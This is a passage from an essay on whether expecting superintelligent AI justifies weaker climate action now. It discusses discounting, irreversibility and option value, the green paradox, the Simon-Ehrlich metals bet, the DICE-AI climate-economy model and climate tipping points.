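Of the 31% of value that remains at year 40, 30 percentage points come from scenarios in which AI never solves the problem. The value of distant benefits therefore depends almost entirely on how likely those scenarios are, and hardly at all on when AI arrives. Doubling the arrival rate to 20% lowers the 40-year figure only from 31% to 30%. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years and someone who expects it in ten should value a sea wall for 2066 about equally, provided they agree on how likely it is that AI will never make the wall unnecessary.

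That chance should also rise with each year that passes without a rescue. After ten years, the 30% becomes 54%, because if AI were going to solve the problem, it might have done so by then. After twenty years it is 76%. A person who began by discounting heavily for AI should therefore reduce the extra discount rate over time, since a fixed rate doesn't take the delay into account.

The example also undervalues the project because it leaves out work that remains useful after AI arrives. If 30% of the later benefit survives the arrival, as in the earlier forty-year project, the benefit due in 40 years keeps about 52% of its value instead of 31%. People will probably also be poorer if no rescue comes, so each unit of benefit would mean more to them. These corrections raise the project's value but don't fully restore it.

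### Irreversible harm and the value of keeping options open

An uncertain future can also be a reason to wait before doing something permanent. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied decisions like whether to develop wild land when nobody can undo the development and people may later learn what the land was worth.

Suppose a dam would be worth 100 if a government builds it now and 60 if it builds it in ten years. Leaving the valley wild would be worth either 0 or 180, with equal chances, and ten years of research would reveal which. The valley is worth 90 on average, so a government that had to make a final choice now would build the dam. If it can wait for the research, it will build the dam and get 60 if the valley proves worthless, and otherwise keep the valley and get 180. That averages 120, so waiting is better than building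 now. Economists call the extra 30 (120 minus the valley's average of 90) the quasi-option value. It comes entirely from being able to act on what the research reveals, not from risk aversion.

This gives a precise form to the claim that people should wait until they know more because AI will upset every plan. Waiting is valuable when it keeps both choices open. With climate change, emitting is the equivalent of building the dam. People who cut emissions can burn fuel again if AI makes carbon removal cheap, but if they emit and it doesn't, they can't bring back the species they have lost.

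Cutting emissions can also be irreversible. A power company that spends billions on a reactor meant to run for sixty years can't get the money back if AI makes energy nearly free in 2040. This is a good reason to prefer cuts that tie up little money in long-lived equipment, such as insulating a house cheaply or not clearing a forest. Refusing to build a new coal plant avoids both the investment and the emissions. Building an unneeded reactor is also easier to bear than cutting emissions too little, because the reactor is wasted only if AI has made the world very rich. Cutting too little does the most damage if AI doesn't solve the problem, and people would then be least able to pay for that damage.

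If a frog species goes extinct, future generations lose the option of having it, unless somebody learns to recreate it. Copper that can be recycled is still available to them after we use it, so option value adds little to the case for conserving copper.

### The green paradox

In Hotelling's model, an owner who expects a cheap substitute for oil has a reason to sell before the substitute arrives. If many owners do this, the price of oil falls, people burn more of it, and emissions rise before the new technology even exists. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn named this effect the "green paradox" in 2008. He was mainly concerned with owners who expect stricter climate policies, but expecting a substitute creates the same incentive.

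In the earlier example, a cheaper backstop lowered today's royalty from $13.50 to $8.10. The possibility of a sudden breakthrough can lower it much further. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an AI breakthrough makes oil worthless. Owners who leave oil in the ground then risk losing its entire value, so they will wait only if the royalty grows by 15% a year instead of 5%. For the royalty to reach $100 in year 40 if no breakthrough happens, it must start at about 25 cents. In this simple model, the belief that AI will soon make oil worthless removes almost all the reward for leaving it in the ground.

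Real fuel markets should react much less. The royalty is only the part of the price above the cost of extraction, and owners won't sell for less than that cost. Where extraction makes up most of the price, as it often does for coal, there isn't much royalty to lose. The model also assumes that owners can pump as fast as they like, but in practice they are limited by their wells, pipelines and rigs. A company that fears a breakthrough may drain its existing wells faster but decline to open a new field that needs twenty years to pay for itself, which would reduce supply later. Farzin (1984), in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, also found that a higher discount rate doesn't always speed up depletion, because the result depends on how much capital extraction and the substitute need and on how large the stock is.

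The substitute may also become cheaper than extraction. Owners would then leave the remaining fuel in the ground, and total emissions could fall despite an early rush to sell. So the green paradox is a reason to worry about emissions before the substitute arrives, but it doesn't show that better technology is bad for the climate. A carbon price or extraction limit that applies now counters the rush, so relaxing such policies because AI is coming would make it worse.

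### The Limits to Growth and a bet on five metals

These models assume that substitutes will be found. The best-known warning that they might not be is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business leaders. Donella Meadows and her co-authors used a computer model of population, industry, food, pollution and resources, based on the engineer Jay Forrester's work. They concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that a sudden decline would probably follow.

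The report's argument relies largely on the arithmetic of exponential growth. A stock that would last 100 years at today's rate of use lasts only about 40 if use grows by 4% a year. Finding a second stock of the same size adds just 15 years. But this arithmetic assumes a fixed stock, while a mine's reserves are the ore that people know about and can profitably extract at current prices with current methods, so they grow when prices rise or methods improve.

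Bostrom writes in *The Future of Humanity* that both the report and *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, predicted economic collapse and mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s. That is unfair to the report, which looked a hundred years ahead. More usefully, Bostrom explains that Malthus and his later followers went wrong because economies grew faster, and populations more slowly, than they expected. Nordhaus (1992) recalled a *Newsweek* cover from two decades earlier announcing that the world was "Running Out of Everything", and observed that by then critics of growth worried less about inadequate resources than about excessive consumption.

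In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that resources would not become more expensive. Ehrlich chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay him any increase in their total inflation-adjusted price over ten years, and Ehrlich would pay Simon any decrease. All five became cheaper, tin and tungsten by more than 60%, and Ehrlich paid $576.

Simon was lucky in the timing of his bet. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, and 59.5% of the bets if they had run for 25 years. The real bet fell in one of the fifteen worst decades for Ehrlich, and 1998 to 2008 was his best. They concluded that nobody should use the bet to justify opposing conservation or environmental regulation.

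Their percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Bets that start in consecutive years share nine of their ten years, so 99 overlapping periods contain only about ten separate decades. Chance alone could produce a majority in so few decades, since a fair coin tossed ten times has more than a one-in-three chance of landing heads at least six times. Their data also stop in 2008, after a steep rise in prices. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) compared each metal's price at the beginning and end of successive decades since 1900, and found that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half the time.

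Other measures and dates give different results. *Luck or Insight*, published by Human Progress, a site sympathetic to Simon, measured the metals' prices in hours of work and found Simon winning 54.2% of the time. That is a reasonable measure of what people can afford but a poor measure of scarcity, because rising wages can make copper more affordable even as it gets harder to mine. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* extended the comparison to 2024. Excluding tungsten, only copper and chromium cost more in real terms in 2024 than in 1980, but only copper and nickel cost less than in 1900.

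The growth in output matters more than the score. Our World in Data reports that the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, yet the long-run prices of the five metals have mostly stayed near their old levels. If these metals had been running out in any sense that mattered to buyers, such growth should have pushed prices up sharply. People found new deposits, learned to work poorer ores, and replaced metals in some of their uses. Telephone companies, for example, swapped copper cables for glass fibre.

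Flat prices don't rule out trouble later. Donella Meadows described an argument that Ehrlich had bet on the wrong indicator, because prices have almost nothing to do with physical scarcity until the very end of depletion, and they leave out much of the social and environmental cost of extraction. The first part agrees well with standard economic theory. Nordhaus calculated that if the royalty begins at 5% of the price and interest is 10%, the price rises by only 8% in the first decade and 19% in the second, but by 41% in the third and 76% in the fourth. A buyer who extrapolated from the first twenty years would badly underestimate the later increases. Still, more than a century is a long time for such a rise to stay hidden in every one of these metals, and the record favours Simon on minerals.

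It gives much less support to people who want to wait for AI. Substitutes appeared because scarcity raised prices, which gave geologists and engineers a financial reason to look for them. Simon was betting on that effort, and he might well have lost if everybody had stopped prospecting in 1980 because they expected a future machine to handle it. The mechanism also works only where somebody owns the resource and can charge for it. A mining company loses its own ore when it digs too much, but a power station that emits carbon dioxide pays nothing for the damage unless a government makes it pay. Nordhaus's term "appropriable" excludes the atmosphere, so a century of cheap copper is weak evidence about whether a substitute for burning coal will spread in time.

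### Kurzweil's abundance and Peacock's reply

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expects accelerating technology to end the scarcity of energy and materials together, rather than supply a series of substitutes. Sunlight brings the Earth several thousand times as much energy as people use, and solar panels are getting cheaper along one of the exponential curves on which his forecasts rely. He expects nanotechnology to improve the panels and energy storage. It would also let machines assemble products molecule by molecule from cheap raw materials, so the cost of most goods would fall to the cost of the information needed to make them.

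This is physically possible. Cheap energy relieves many other shortages by making it affordable to desalinate seawater or extract metals from poor ores. But molecular assembly can only rearrange or replace a scarce element, not create it, and machines that can build most goods this way still don't exist two decades after the book. Kurzweil's solar forecast is easier to check. In 2011 he said that solar power was doubling every two years and was eight doublings away from meeting all of the world's energy needs, which would happen around 2027. Solar has grown much faster than most energy analysts expected, but in 2024 it supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of all its energy. Kurzweil was right that solar would grow quickly but badly wrong about the date, which is what matters to anyone who plans to burn coal until a substitute is ready.

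The philosopher Kent Peacock argues in *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity* (2017) that Kurzweil and other singularity theorists greatly underestimate how much technological development depends on a healthy biosphere, the living systems that supply food, clean water and a tolerable climate. He wants work on information technology to continue, but doesn't think people can rely on hypothetical advances in AI to solve their ecological problems. He would do everything possible to encourage human ingenuity, because it has produced the innovations that got people through earlier threats to their survival.

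Peacock's faith in ingenuity is close to Simon's, but they disagree about how serious the limits are. His point about dependence also challenges the assumption in the arrival-rate example that AI's arrival rate stays at 10% whatever happens to the world. Neglecting ecological damage could delay the AI that is supposed to solve it. If the damage led to wars, failed harvests or broken supply chains that halved the rate to 5%, the chance that AI arrives within twenty years would fall from 86% to 63%.

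Peacock's objection matters more the longer superintelligence takes to arrive. A warmer climate is unlikely to do enough damage in five or ten years to stop companies from building chips and data centres, and richer countries can move or protect these facilities. Over fifty years, it is much more plausible that AI progress would depend on the climate. The objection is therefore weak against someone who is confident that superintelligence will arrive by 2035. It is more serious for Kurzweil's original date of 2045, and for anyone who admits that the forecast could be wrong by decades.

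Even a complete technical success might not end scarcity permanently. Bostrom points out that if people can upload their minds to computers, each upload could copy itself without limit, and that unless something restricted the copying, the population could quickly outgrow its resources, as Malthus feared. Cheap solar power would only raise the population at which this happens.

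## Climate-economy models that include AI

Because nobody owns the atmosphere, unregulated markets put no price on emitting carbon dioxide. Economists use integrated assessment models, which combine simple models of the economy and the climate, to work out what the price should be. In these models, economic output produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output.

AI could affect every part of that loop. It can raise emissions through economic growth and data centres, but it can also save fuel and help people cope with a hotter climate. Whether very productive AI would reduce the need to cut emissions depends on how large each effect is.

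### How DICE works

The best-known of these models is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. William Nordhaus, who introduced the backstop, has been developing it since about 1990. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) describes a recent version. DICE starts from the standard theory of growth, in which society consumes less today to build factories and machines that let it consume more later. It treats cutting emissions as another such investment, which costs money now and prevents damage later.

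Workers, capital and technology produce the world's output. Each dollar of output comes with a certain amount of carbon dioxide, called the economy's carbon intensity. The model calculates how much of the gas stays in the air, how far it warms the planet and how much output the warming destroys. If *T* is the warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times, the share of output lost each year is

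0.003467 × *T*²

That comes to 3.12% at 3°C and 12.5% at 6°C. The losses include harm to things without a market price, such as health, where estimates exist. About half of the 3°C figure comes from published damage studies, 1% of output is for tipping points, and the remaining 0.5% is the modellers' own allowance for what the studies leave out. Barrage and Nordhaus call damage the thorniest issue in climate economics and warn that they fitted the formula to warming of 1 to 4°C.

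Cutting emissions also costs output. Eliminating them would have taken about 11% of world output in 2020, and in the model this falls to 2.7% by 2100. DICE also includes a backstop, a carbon-free technology that can replace all fossil fuels. In 2050 it costs $515 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided.

The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A modeller can find it by running the model twice, the second time with an extra tonne of emissions, and adding up the consumption lost in each later year, giving less weight to more distant losses. If governments tax emissions at this rate, companies will make every cut that costs less than the damage it prevents. Modellers can also use DICE to search for the policy that gives people the most welfare over time, and under that policy the social cost of carbon equals the best carbon tax.

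### Adding AI

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026), a preprint from August, adds AI to the DICE model as a separate sector with its own workers and capital. In the new model, DICE-AI, this sector affects the rest of the model in four ways.

In the model, AI raises growth by letting machines take over more tasks and by speeding up innovation, though the boost to innovation shrinks as new ideas become harder to find. AI also adds emissions through computing, because data centres and their equipment cause more emissions per dollar of capital than the rest of the economy does. The model counts the emissions from both building and running them. AI also saves emissions directly, for instance by running power grids more efficiently. The model lets these savings grow to 10% of all emissions at no cost, a figure based on published estimates by the economist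 Nicholas Stern's team, the International Energy Agency and others. Finally, AI improves adaptation, for example through better flood warnings. It can eventually prevent 42% of climate damage, and it achieves half of that reduction by 2050. The 42% is closer to a guess than a measurement, because it rests mainly on an assumption that unlimited AI would halve the damage in sectors where adaptation helps, such as farming and health.

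The model covers two futures. In the modest one, AI matters about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. Without AI, growth in the model slows to 1.8% a year by 2100. In the stronger future, AI works like a new industrial revolution, and growth rises to 4.1% a year by 2100. That figure is based on the past three industrial revolutions, each of which multiplied the growth rate by between 2.1 and 2.5.

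### Extra warming and its cost

Under weak climate policy, the average world carbon price starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year. Without AI, the world then emits 61.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100. Modest AI adds 12.8 billion tonnes by enlarging the economy and 9.9 billion through computing, but cuts about 8 billion, which brings the total to 76.2 billion. The planet is 0.1°C warmer in 2100 than without AI. In the industrial-revolution case, AI adds 21.2 billion tonnes by enlarging the economy and 40.4 billion through computing, but cuts about 12 billion, which brings the total to 111.1 billion. AI adds 0.8°C in this case, and warming reaches 4.2°C.

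The 40 billion tonnes from computing, roughly as much carbon dioxide as the whole world emits today, is the least reliable of these numbers. It depends on the assumption that the AI sector decarbonises no faster than the rest of the economy after 2050. Data centres run on electricity, which is easier to produce without carbon emissions than steel or jet fuel, and their owners would be extremely rich by then. Cleaner power for data centres and the factories that supply them could prevent much of these emissions, and therefore much of the extra 0.8°C.

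Ye and colleagues express AI's gains and costs as permanent changes in consumption. Under weak policy, modest AI raises consumption by 7.6%, and climate costs offset 1.6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the gain. The stronger AI raises consumption by 87%, and climate costs offset 23 points, or about a quarter. People are still much better off with AI in both cases. With the best carbon tax, climate costs fall to about 4% of the gain from modest AI and 1% of the gain from the stronger AI, because the tax prevents most of the harm without giving up much growth.

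These fractions depend heavily on how warming damages the economy. If warming slows economic growth, instead of removing a share of each year's output, climate costs under weak policy are 106% of the gains from modest AI, so AI would leave people slightly worse off. With a milder damage formula, the costs are 5% of the gains.

The permanent loss of 1.6% may also include damage that AI didn't cause. By DICE's formula, an extra 0.1°C in 2100 destroys only about another 0.25% of output, and the gap in temperature becomes large only after 2100. That seems too little to produce a loss of this size. The baseline for the loss is a world that has AI but keeps the temperatures of standard DICE. If those are the temperatures under DICE's best policy, which seems likely, the loss includes harm from weak climate policy that would have happened without AI.

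They also asked how much AI applications would have to save for AI to cancel its own emissions under weak policy. The answer was a cut in carbon intensity of about 28% in the modest case and 90% in the stronger one. Sweden, which has taxed carbon effectively for decades, took 4 years and 26 years to achieve comparable declines. A 28% cut is well above the model's 10% but not absurd, since Stern's team put possible savings as high as 24% of emissions in the sectors it covered. The 90% is much harder. (In 2100 itself a cut of about half would be enough, going by the paper's own emission figures, so the 90% presumably applies over a longer period in which the AI sector keeps growing.)

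### Why the carbon price falls first and rises later

The carbon prices are most relevant to whether people should do less now. This table shows the social cost of carbon in 2019 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Climate policy | AI | 2025 | 2050 | 2100 | Highest warming this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | $84 | $166 | $492 | 3.4°C |
| Weak | Modest | $61 | $126 | $376 | 3.5°C |
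| Weak | Industrial revolution | $105 | $396 | $4,239 | 4.2°C |
| Best carbon tax | None | $69 | $132 | $356 | 2.6°C |
| Best carbon tax | Modest | $53 | $105 | $291 | 2.8°C |
| Best carbon tax | Industrial revolution | $36 | $105 | $557 | 3.3°C |
| 2°C limit | None | $105 | $222 | $524 | 2.0°C |
| 2°C limit | Modest | $98 | $226 | $521 | 2.0°C |
| 2°C limit | Industrial revolution | $171 | $677 | $481 | 2.0°C |

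Modest AI lowers the best carbon tax in all three years, because adaptation reduces the damage by more than the extra growth increases it. The stronger AI roughly halves the best tax for today, from $69 to $36, but raises the best tax for 2100 from $356 to $557.

Part of the early fall comes from adaptation and part from the way economists compare money at different dates. They usually follow the Ramsey rule, named after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

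*r* = ρ + η*g*

Here *r* is the discount rate on future consumption and *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The rate ρ discounts welfare merely because it comes later, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. DICE-AI sets ρ at 1.1% and η at 1.35, so the discount rate is 3.8% with 2% growth and 6.6% with 4.1% growth. Faster growth makes future people richer, so a dollar they lose counts for less today.

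But a richer world also has more to lose. DICE calculates climate damage as a percentage of output, so a storm or heatwave that destroys 1% of the economy costs more in a bigger economy. Suppose some damage 50 years from now would cost $100 if output grew by 2% a year. At 4.1% growth, the same percentage loss would cost about $277. Discounted to today, the first loss is worth about $15 and the second about $11. The larger loss therefore offsets most of the effect of heavier discounting.

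A simplified formula gives the general result. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today stays in the air forever and destroys a share *d* of output *Y* every year. Output grows at the rate *g*, and population is constant. Adding up the discounted damage gives

social cost of carbon = *dY* / (ρ + (η − 1)*g*)

If η is 1, growth drops out of the denominator and the two effects cancel. If η is greater than 1, as in DICE and DICE-AI, faster growth makes the price a smaller share of output. This lowers the price today, because faster growth hasn't yet raised output. Later, the price per tonne is higher, because output has grown by more than enough to offset the smaller share.

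Golosov, Hassler and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Taxes on Fossil Fuel in General Equilibrium*, proved the exact cancellation in a much fuller model. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) still describes their framework as the standard benchmark for carbon pricing. They assumed that welfare is logarithmic in consumption (η = 1), that each extra unit of carbon in the air destroys the same fraction of output, that carbon leaves the air at rates that don't depend on how much is there, and that people save a constant share of income. The best carbon tax is then a fixed share of current output. That share depends on how much people discount the future, how much damage carbon does and how long it stays in the air. Future growth, population and technology don't affect it.

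By this result, expecting AI to make our descendants rich is no reason to tax carbon at a smaller share of output today. If AI invents cheap clean energy in 2040, the world will burn less fuel afterwards, but a tonne emitted this year will do just as much damage and should be taxed the same. Only removing carbon from the air or adapting to its effects would lower the damage from that tonne. If carbon otherwise stayed in the air forever and ρ were 1%, a machine that removed it all at no cost thirty years from now would prevent about three-quarters of the damage, measured in today's money.

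In the fatalistic form of the argument, a yearly chance of extinction adds to ρ, for the same reason as in the arrival-rate example, and a higher ρ sharply lowers the best carbon tax. When Golosov and colleagues lowered ρ from 1.5% to 0.1%, their best tax rose from $57 to $500 per tonne of carbon (about $16 to $136 per tonne of carbon dioxide). Someone who expects AI to kill everyone soon therefore has a more consistent reason to want a low carbon tax than someone who expects it to make everyone rich.

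DICE-AI gives some support to doing less now. A planner certain that AI would drive an industrial revolution, the strongest AI case in the model, would tax carbon at $36 in 2025, about half the usual rate, and accept 3.3°C of warming this century instead of 2.6°C. But that tax is still about five times the average carbon price in the weak-policy scenario that year, so even this case supports doing more than the weak policy does. The tax falls to $19 under the milder damage formula, still almost three times the weak-policy price, and rises to $313 if warming damages growth itself.

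With the stronger AI, the best policy in 2100 eliminates all emissions. The best tax is $557 a tonne and the backstop costs about $490, so replacing every remaining source of emissions is cheaper than living with the damage. Without AI, the best policy in 2100 leaves 23% of emissions in place. Under the 2°C limit, the world switches to the backstop earlier in the century, which is why the price is lower in 2100 than in 2050. The $4,239 under weak policy is far less reliable because it depends on damage from warming that eventually reaches 6.9°C, well beyond the range covered by the evidence behind the damage formula.

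### Climate policy and investment in AI

Ye and colleagues found that stricter climate policy increases the best rate of AI investment, even though AI adds to emissions in this model. With modest AI, moving from weak policy to a 2°C limit raises that rate in 2100 from 3.3% of output to 3.7%. With the stronger AI, it rises from 5.1% to 12.7%. They explain that warming lowers the future return on AI capital by destroying part of the output that AI would help produce, and that climate policy protects this return.

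This explanation probably accounts for only part of the rise. In DICE-AI, an imaginary planner chooses investment for the whole world and takes AI's emissions into account. Under weak policy, the planner can't cut emissions directly, so it may hold back AI to limit warming. Private companies wouldn't, because they don't pay for the damage their emissions cause. The result is therefore better evidence that climate policy and AI investment are compatible than that carbon taxes would make AI companies invest more.

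In the model, outweighing can also occur without undercutting. In 2050, under the best policy, the planner spends 16 cents on cutting emissions for every dollar of AI investment if AI is modest, but only 3 cents if AI is like an industrial revolution, because returns on AI investment are then much higher. But the planner spends more in total on cutting emissions in the second case, about $1.8 trillion that year compared with $1 trillion.

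### What happens at 30% growth

None of this describes a singularity. Growth of 4.1% a year doubles income in about 17 years, so people would notice the change but could still plan around it. DICE-AI also leaves out the sudden breakthrough that the hopeful argument relies on. However capable AI becomes in the model, it can cut at most 10% of emissions for free and prevent at most 42% of climate damage through adaptation. The cost of the backstop follows the same fixed path as in ordinary DICE, so AI never makes clean energy cheaper. In the model's results, climate policy is still needed when AI mainly makes the economy bigger.

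Other economists expect much faster growth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that once machines can do all the work, growth no longer depends on the supply of people but on how fast the economy can add computers and robots. Growth could then approach 20 to 30% a year, the rate at which computing power has historically increased.

If output grows by 30% a year, it rises about 14-fold in ten years. For emissions to stay level, carbon intensity, the emissions per dollar of output, has to fall by about 23% a year (1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77), reaching about 7% of its current level after ten years. World carbon intensity fell by about 1.8% a year between 2015 and 2021. If it kept falling at that rate while output grew by 30% a year, yearly emissions would be more than eleven times as high after a decade.

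That outcome is impossible, since nobody could dig up and burn so much coal, oil and gas in ten years. Growth this fast would need either a very rapid switch to other sources of energy or an economy that used far less energy per dollar. Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem by assuming that energy won't hold growth back. They suggest that enough investment could overcome the shortages and that AI might bring new sources such as fusion, but they call these possibilities highly speculative. Anyone who predicts 30% growth already assumes a solution to much of the energy problem, so the prediction isn't evidence that AI will solve it.

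Growth this fast would also make the effects of discounting and damage cancel less completely. With DICE's values, ρ = 1% and η = 1.5, the simplified formula gives a carbon price today that is one-eighth as high with 30% annual growth as with 2%. But the price would then rise along with output, and after about nine years it would be higher than in the slow-growing world. A coal plant built today would run for several decades, so its owners should expect the higher price to apply for most of its life, unless AI had by then made carbon removal or adaptation cheap.

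### Uncertain growth

DICE-AI runs its two futures separately, and in each the planner knows from the start how much growth AI will bring, which real governments don't know. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, built a version of DICE in which productivity growth is random. They matched its fluctuations to the historical record and assumed that people would pay to avoid economic risk, as investors do. The uncertainty raised the social cost of carbon in 2005 by 65%, to about $17 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Adding possible tipping points, such as the irreversible melting of the Greenland ice sheet, raised it to about $34. These results don't transfer directly to AI, which could change growth in ways without precedent in their data, but they show that calculating one carbon price from the average of a few possible growth rates can give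 too low a price.

DICE-AI appears to be the only integrated assessment model to include AI's effects on growth, emissions and adaptation together, so nobody has yet checked its results with a rival model. Most of the disagreement comes from studies with a narrower scope. Some project that AI will prevent more emissions than data centres cause, but they leave out the emissions from a larger economy, which account for more than half of the increase in Ye and colleagues' modest case. A useful rival model would let AI lower the cost of clean energy and carbon removal, with a sudden breakthrough possible but not certain.

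Cai and colleagues suggest one way to act before such a model exists. In their calculations where only growth is random, the social cost of carbon in 2100 averages about $78 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with a 10% chance that it exceeds about $190. They argue that governments should judge research into carbon removal by its value in futures where this cost is high, instead of comparing its expected results with the average cost. The research could take decades, so governments would have to start paying for it long before they know whether AI will make it unnecessary.

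## Climate science and AI forecasts: damage, repair and their timing

To prevent lasting climate damage, AI must either arrive before the damage occurs or be able to undo it afterwards. Physics limits both options, because some changes become permanent if the world warms enough, and removing carbon dioxide from the air takes a minimum amount of energy.

### Warming follows the total

Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that the planet's temperature depends mainly on the total people have emitted. If yearly emissions fell by half, the planet would keep warming, but about half as fast. *Overconfidence in overshoot* (Rogelj, 2023) explains that this warming should stop once people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit, and that temperatures should fall only if people remove more. Climate scientists use "overshoot" for a path that passes a temperature limit and later returns below it.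 Letting emissions continue until AI arrives would mean planning for a large overshoot.

In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. At that rate, about 220 billion tonnes cause 0.1°C of warming. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so it adds another 0.1°C every five or six years.

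Warming had reached about 1.4°C above pre-industrial levels by 2025, and a scientist quoted in Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth's first climate tipping point* expected it to pass 1.5°C around 2030. The article puts warming under current policies at about 3°C. In 2023, Rogelj's central estimate was 2.4°C by the end of the century, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 3°C.

### Tipping points

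Some damage doesn't grow smoothly with temperature, because parts of the climate system have tipping points, thresholds past which they keep changing even if the warming stops. As an ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, which melts it faster.

The thresholds below come from the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, a synthesis by a large group of scientists. They are rough, and experts have revised some of them a great deal. In 2022, *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay and colleagues) gave central estimates of 4°C for the Atlantic circulation and 3.5°C for the Amazon from warming alone.

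| Part of the climate | Warming at which it may tip | How long the change takes | What later cooling could restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | About 1.2°C, already passed | Years to decades | Reefs that still have living coral, if warming falls towards 1°C |
| Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets | About 1.5°C, with some risk since 1°C | Centuries to millennia | Cooling slows the loss, but ice regrows very slowly |
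| Atlantic overturning circulation | About 2°C, possibly less | Decades to centuries | Models disagree |
| Amazon rainforest | Below 2°C, if deforestation continues | Decades to a century | Some forest, but not extinct species |

AI is already too late to prevent damage to coral reefs, which suffered their worst bleaching on record in 2024 and 2025. The IPCC expects reefs to decline by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5°C of warming and by more than 99% at 2°C. A superintelligence that arrived in 2030 could help save the remaining reefs.

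Ice sheets are the best evidence for the hopeful argument. They respond so slowly that they can survive a temporary overshoot of their temperature thresholds if the planet cools again soon enough. An AI that brought temperatures down within decades might prevent most of the eventual melting. Delay would still raise sea levels, however. In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024) calculated that each century above 1.5°C adds about 40 centimetres to sea level by 2300, on top of about 80 centimetres expected anyway. In a high-risk case, the rise could be around three times their central estimate.

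### The dispute over the Atlantic

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and cold deep water back south. Its collapse would make northern Europe much colder and cut the land available for growing wheat and maize by more than half, according to Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'*.

Scientists disagree about how close that is. *Meridionally consistent decline in the observed western boundary contribution* (Xing, Elipot and colleagues, 2026) used instruments moored at four latitudes and found that the deep flow on the western side of the Atlantic had weakened over two decades. A strengthening on the eastern side partly offset this. Projections vary even more. A 2026 study described by Live Science corrected climate models against observations and predicted a weakening of 43 to 59% by 2100 under moderate emissions. The ordinary model average for the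 same emissions is about 32%, according to ICCI's *AMOC May Weaken by Around 50% This Century with Even "Moderate" Emissions* (2026). Caltech's *Atlantic Ocean Current Expected to Undergo Limited Weakening with Climate Change* also used observations to correct models, but concluded that the weakening would be limited.

For anyone counting on AI, the date when the circulation's collapse becomes unavoidable matters more than the date of the collapse itself. tportal's *Zbogom blagoj europskoj klimi*, a Croatian news article, describes a set of 21 simulations that put the chance that collapse is already unavoidable at between 10 and 23%. If the world waited until 2100 to reach net-zero emissions, that chance would rise to 80%. In the simulations, the collapse came an average of 84 years after the point of no return, and never before about 2060. A scientist at Britain's Met Office welcomed the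 study but warned that its model has limitations and that researchers need to check the result with other models. If the result is roughly right, AI could arrive decades before the circulation collapses and still be too late to prevent the collapse by cutting emissions.

Cooling the planet might save the Atlantic overturning circulation. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, warmed a simulated Earth by up to 10°C, held its temperature steady for a while and then cooled it again. The circulation weakened by about a tenth of its original strength for each degree of warming. It recovered as the planet cooled, even from levels that many scientists would count as a collapse. But the Greenland ice sheet kept shrinking when warming stopped and was still much smaller when temperatures returned to their pre-industrial level.

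This is good news, but it comes from one model and contradicts older work in which a collapsed circulation stayed collapsed long after the cause had gone. Findings also differ on whether the speed of warming matters. Guo and colleagues tripled the rate of emissions and found that the circulation still depended only on how warm the planet was. Researchers at Utrecht University, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), argue that how fast the Earth warms could decide whether the circulation survives.

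The cooling in Guo and colleagues' experiment was also very fast by practical standards, at about 0.25°C a decade. At 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for each 0.1°C, people would have to remove about 55 billion tonnes a year to achieve it, more than the world now emits.

### What doesn't come back

Bringing global warming back down to 1.5°C wouldn't restore the world to its earlier state. Schleussner and colleagues list the deep ocean, soil carbon, crop yields and biodiversity among the things that would recover late or not at all. Mountain glaciers, whose meltwater people rely on in dry seasons, wouldn't regain their former size for centuries, according to *Irreversible glacier change and trough water for centuries after overshooting 1.5 °C*.

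Extinction is harder to reverse than any of these. A superintelligence might rebuild a frog from preserved DNA, but most species that go extinct leave no usable sample, and many were never named. Cooling the planet also can't restore the schooling and income a poor family lost in a flood.

### How large a repair would be

Rogelj's central estimate is that reversing 0.1°C of warming requires removing 220 billion tonnes of CO2, which agrees with the IPCC's figure for the emissions that cause it. The real number could be much higher. He points out that even emission paths designed to keep peak warming at or below 1.6°C carry about a one-in-six chance of reaching 2°C. Returning to 1.5°C would then require removing 1,100 billion tonnes. He also estimates a one-in-six chance that the planet warms by more than another 0.2°C after net emissions reach zero.

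Physics sets a minimum for the energy this takes. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of the air, and separating a thinly mixed gas requires at least

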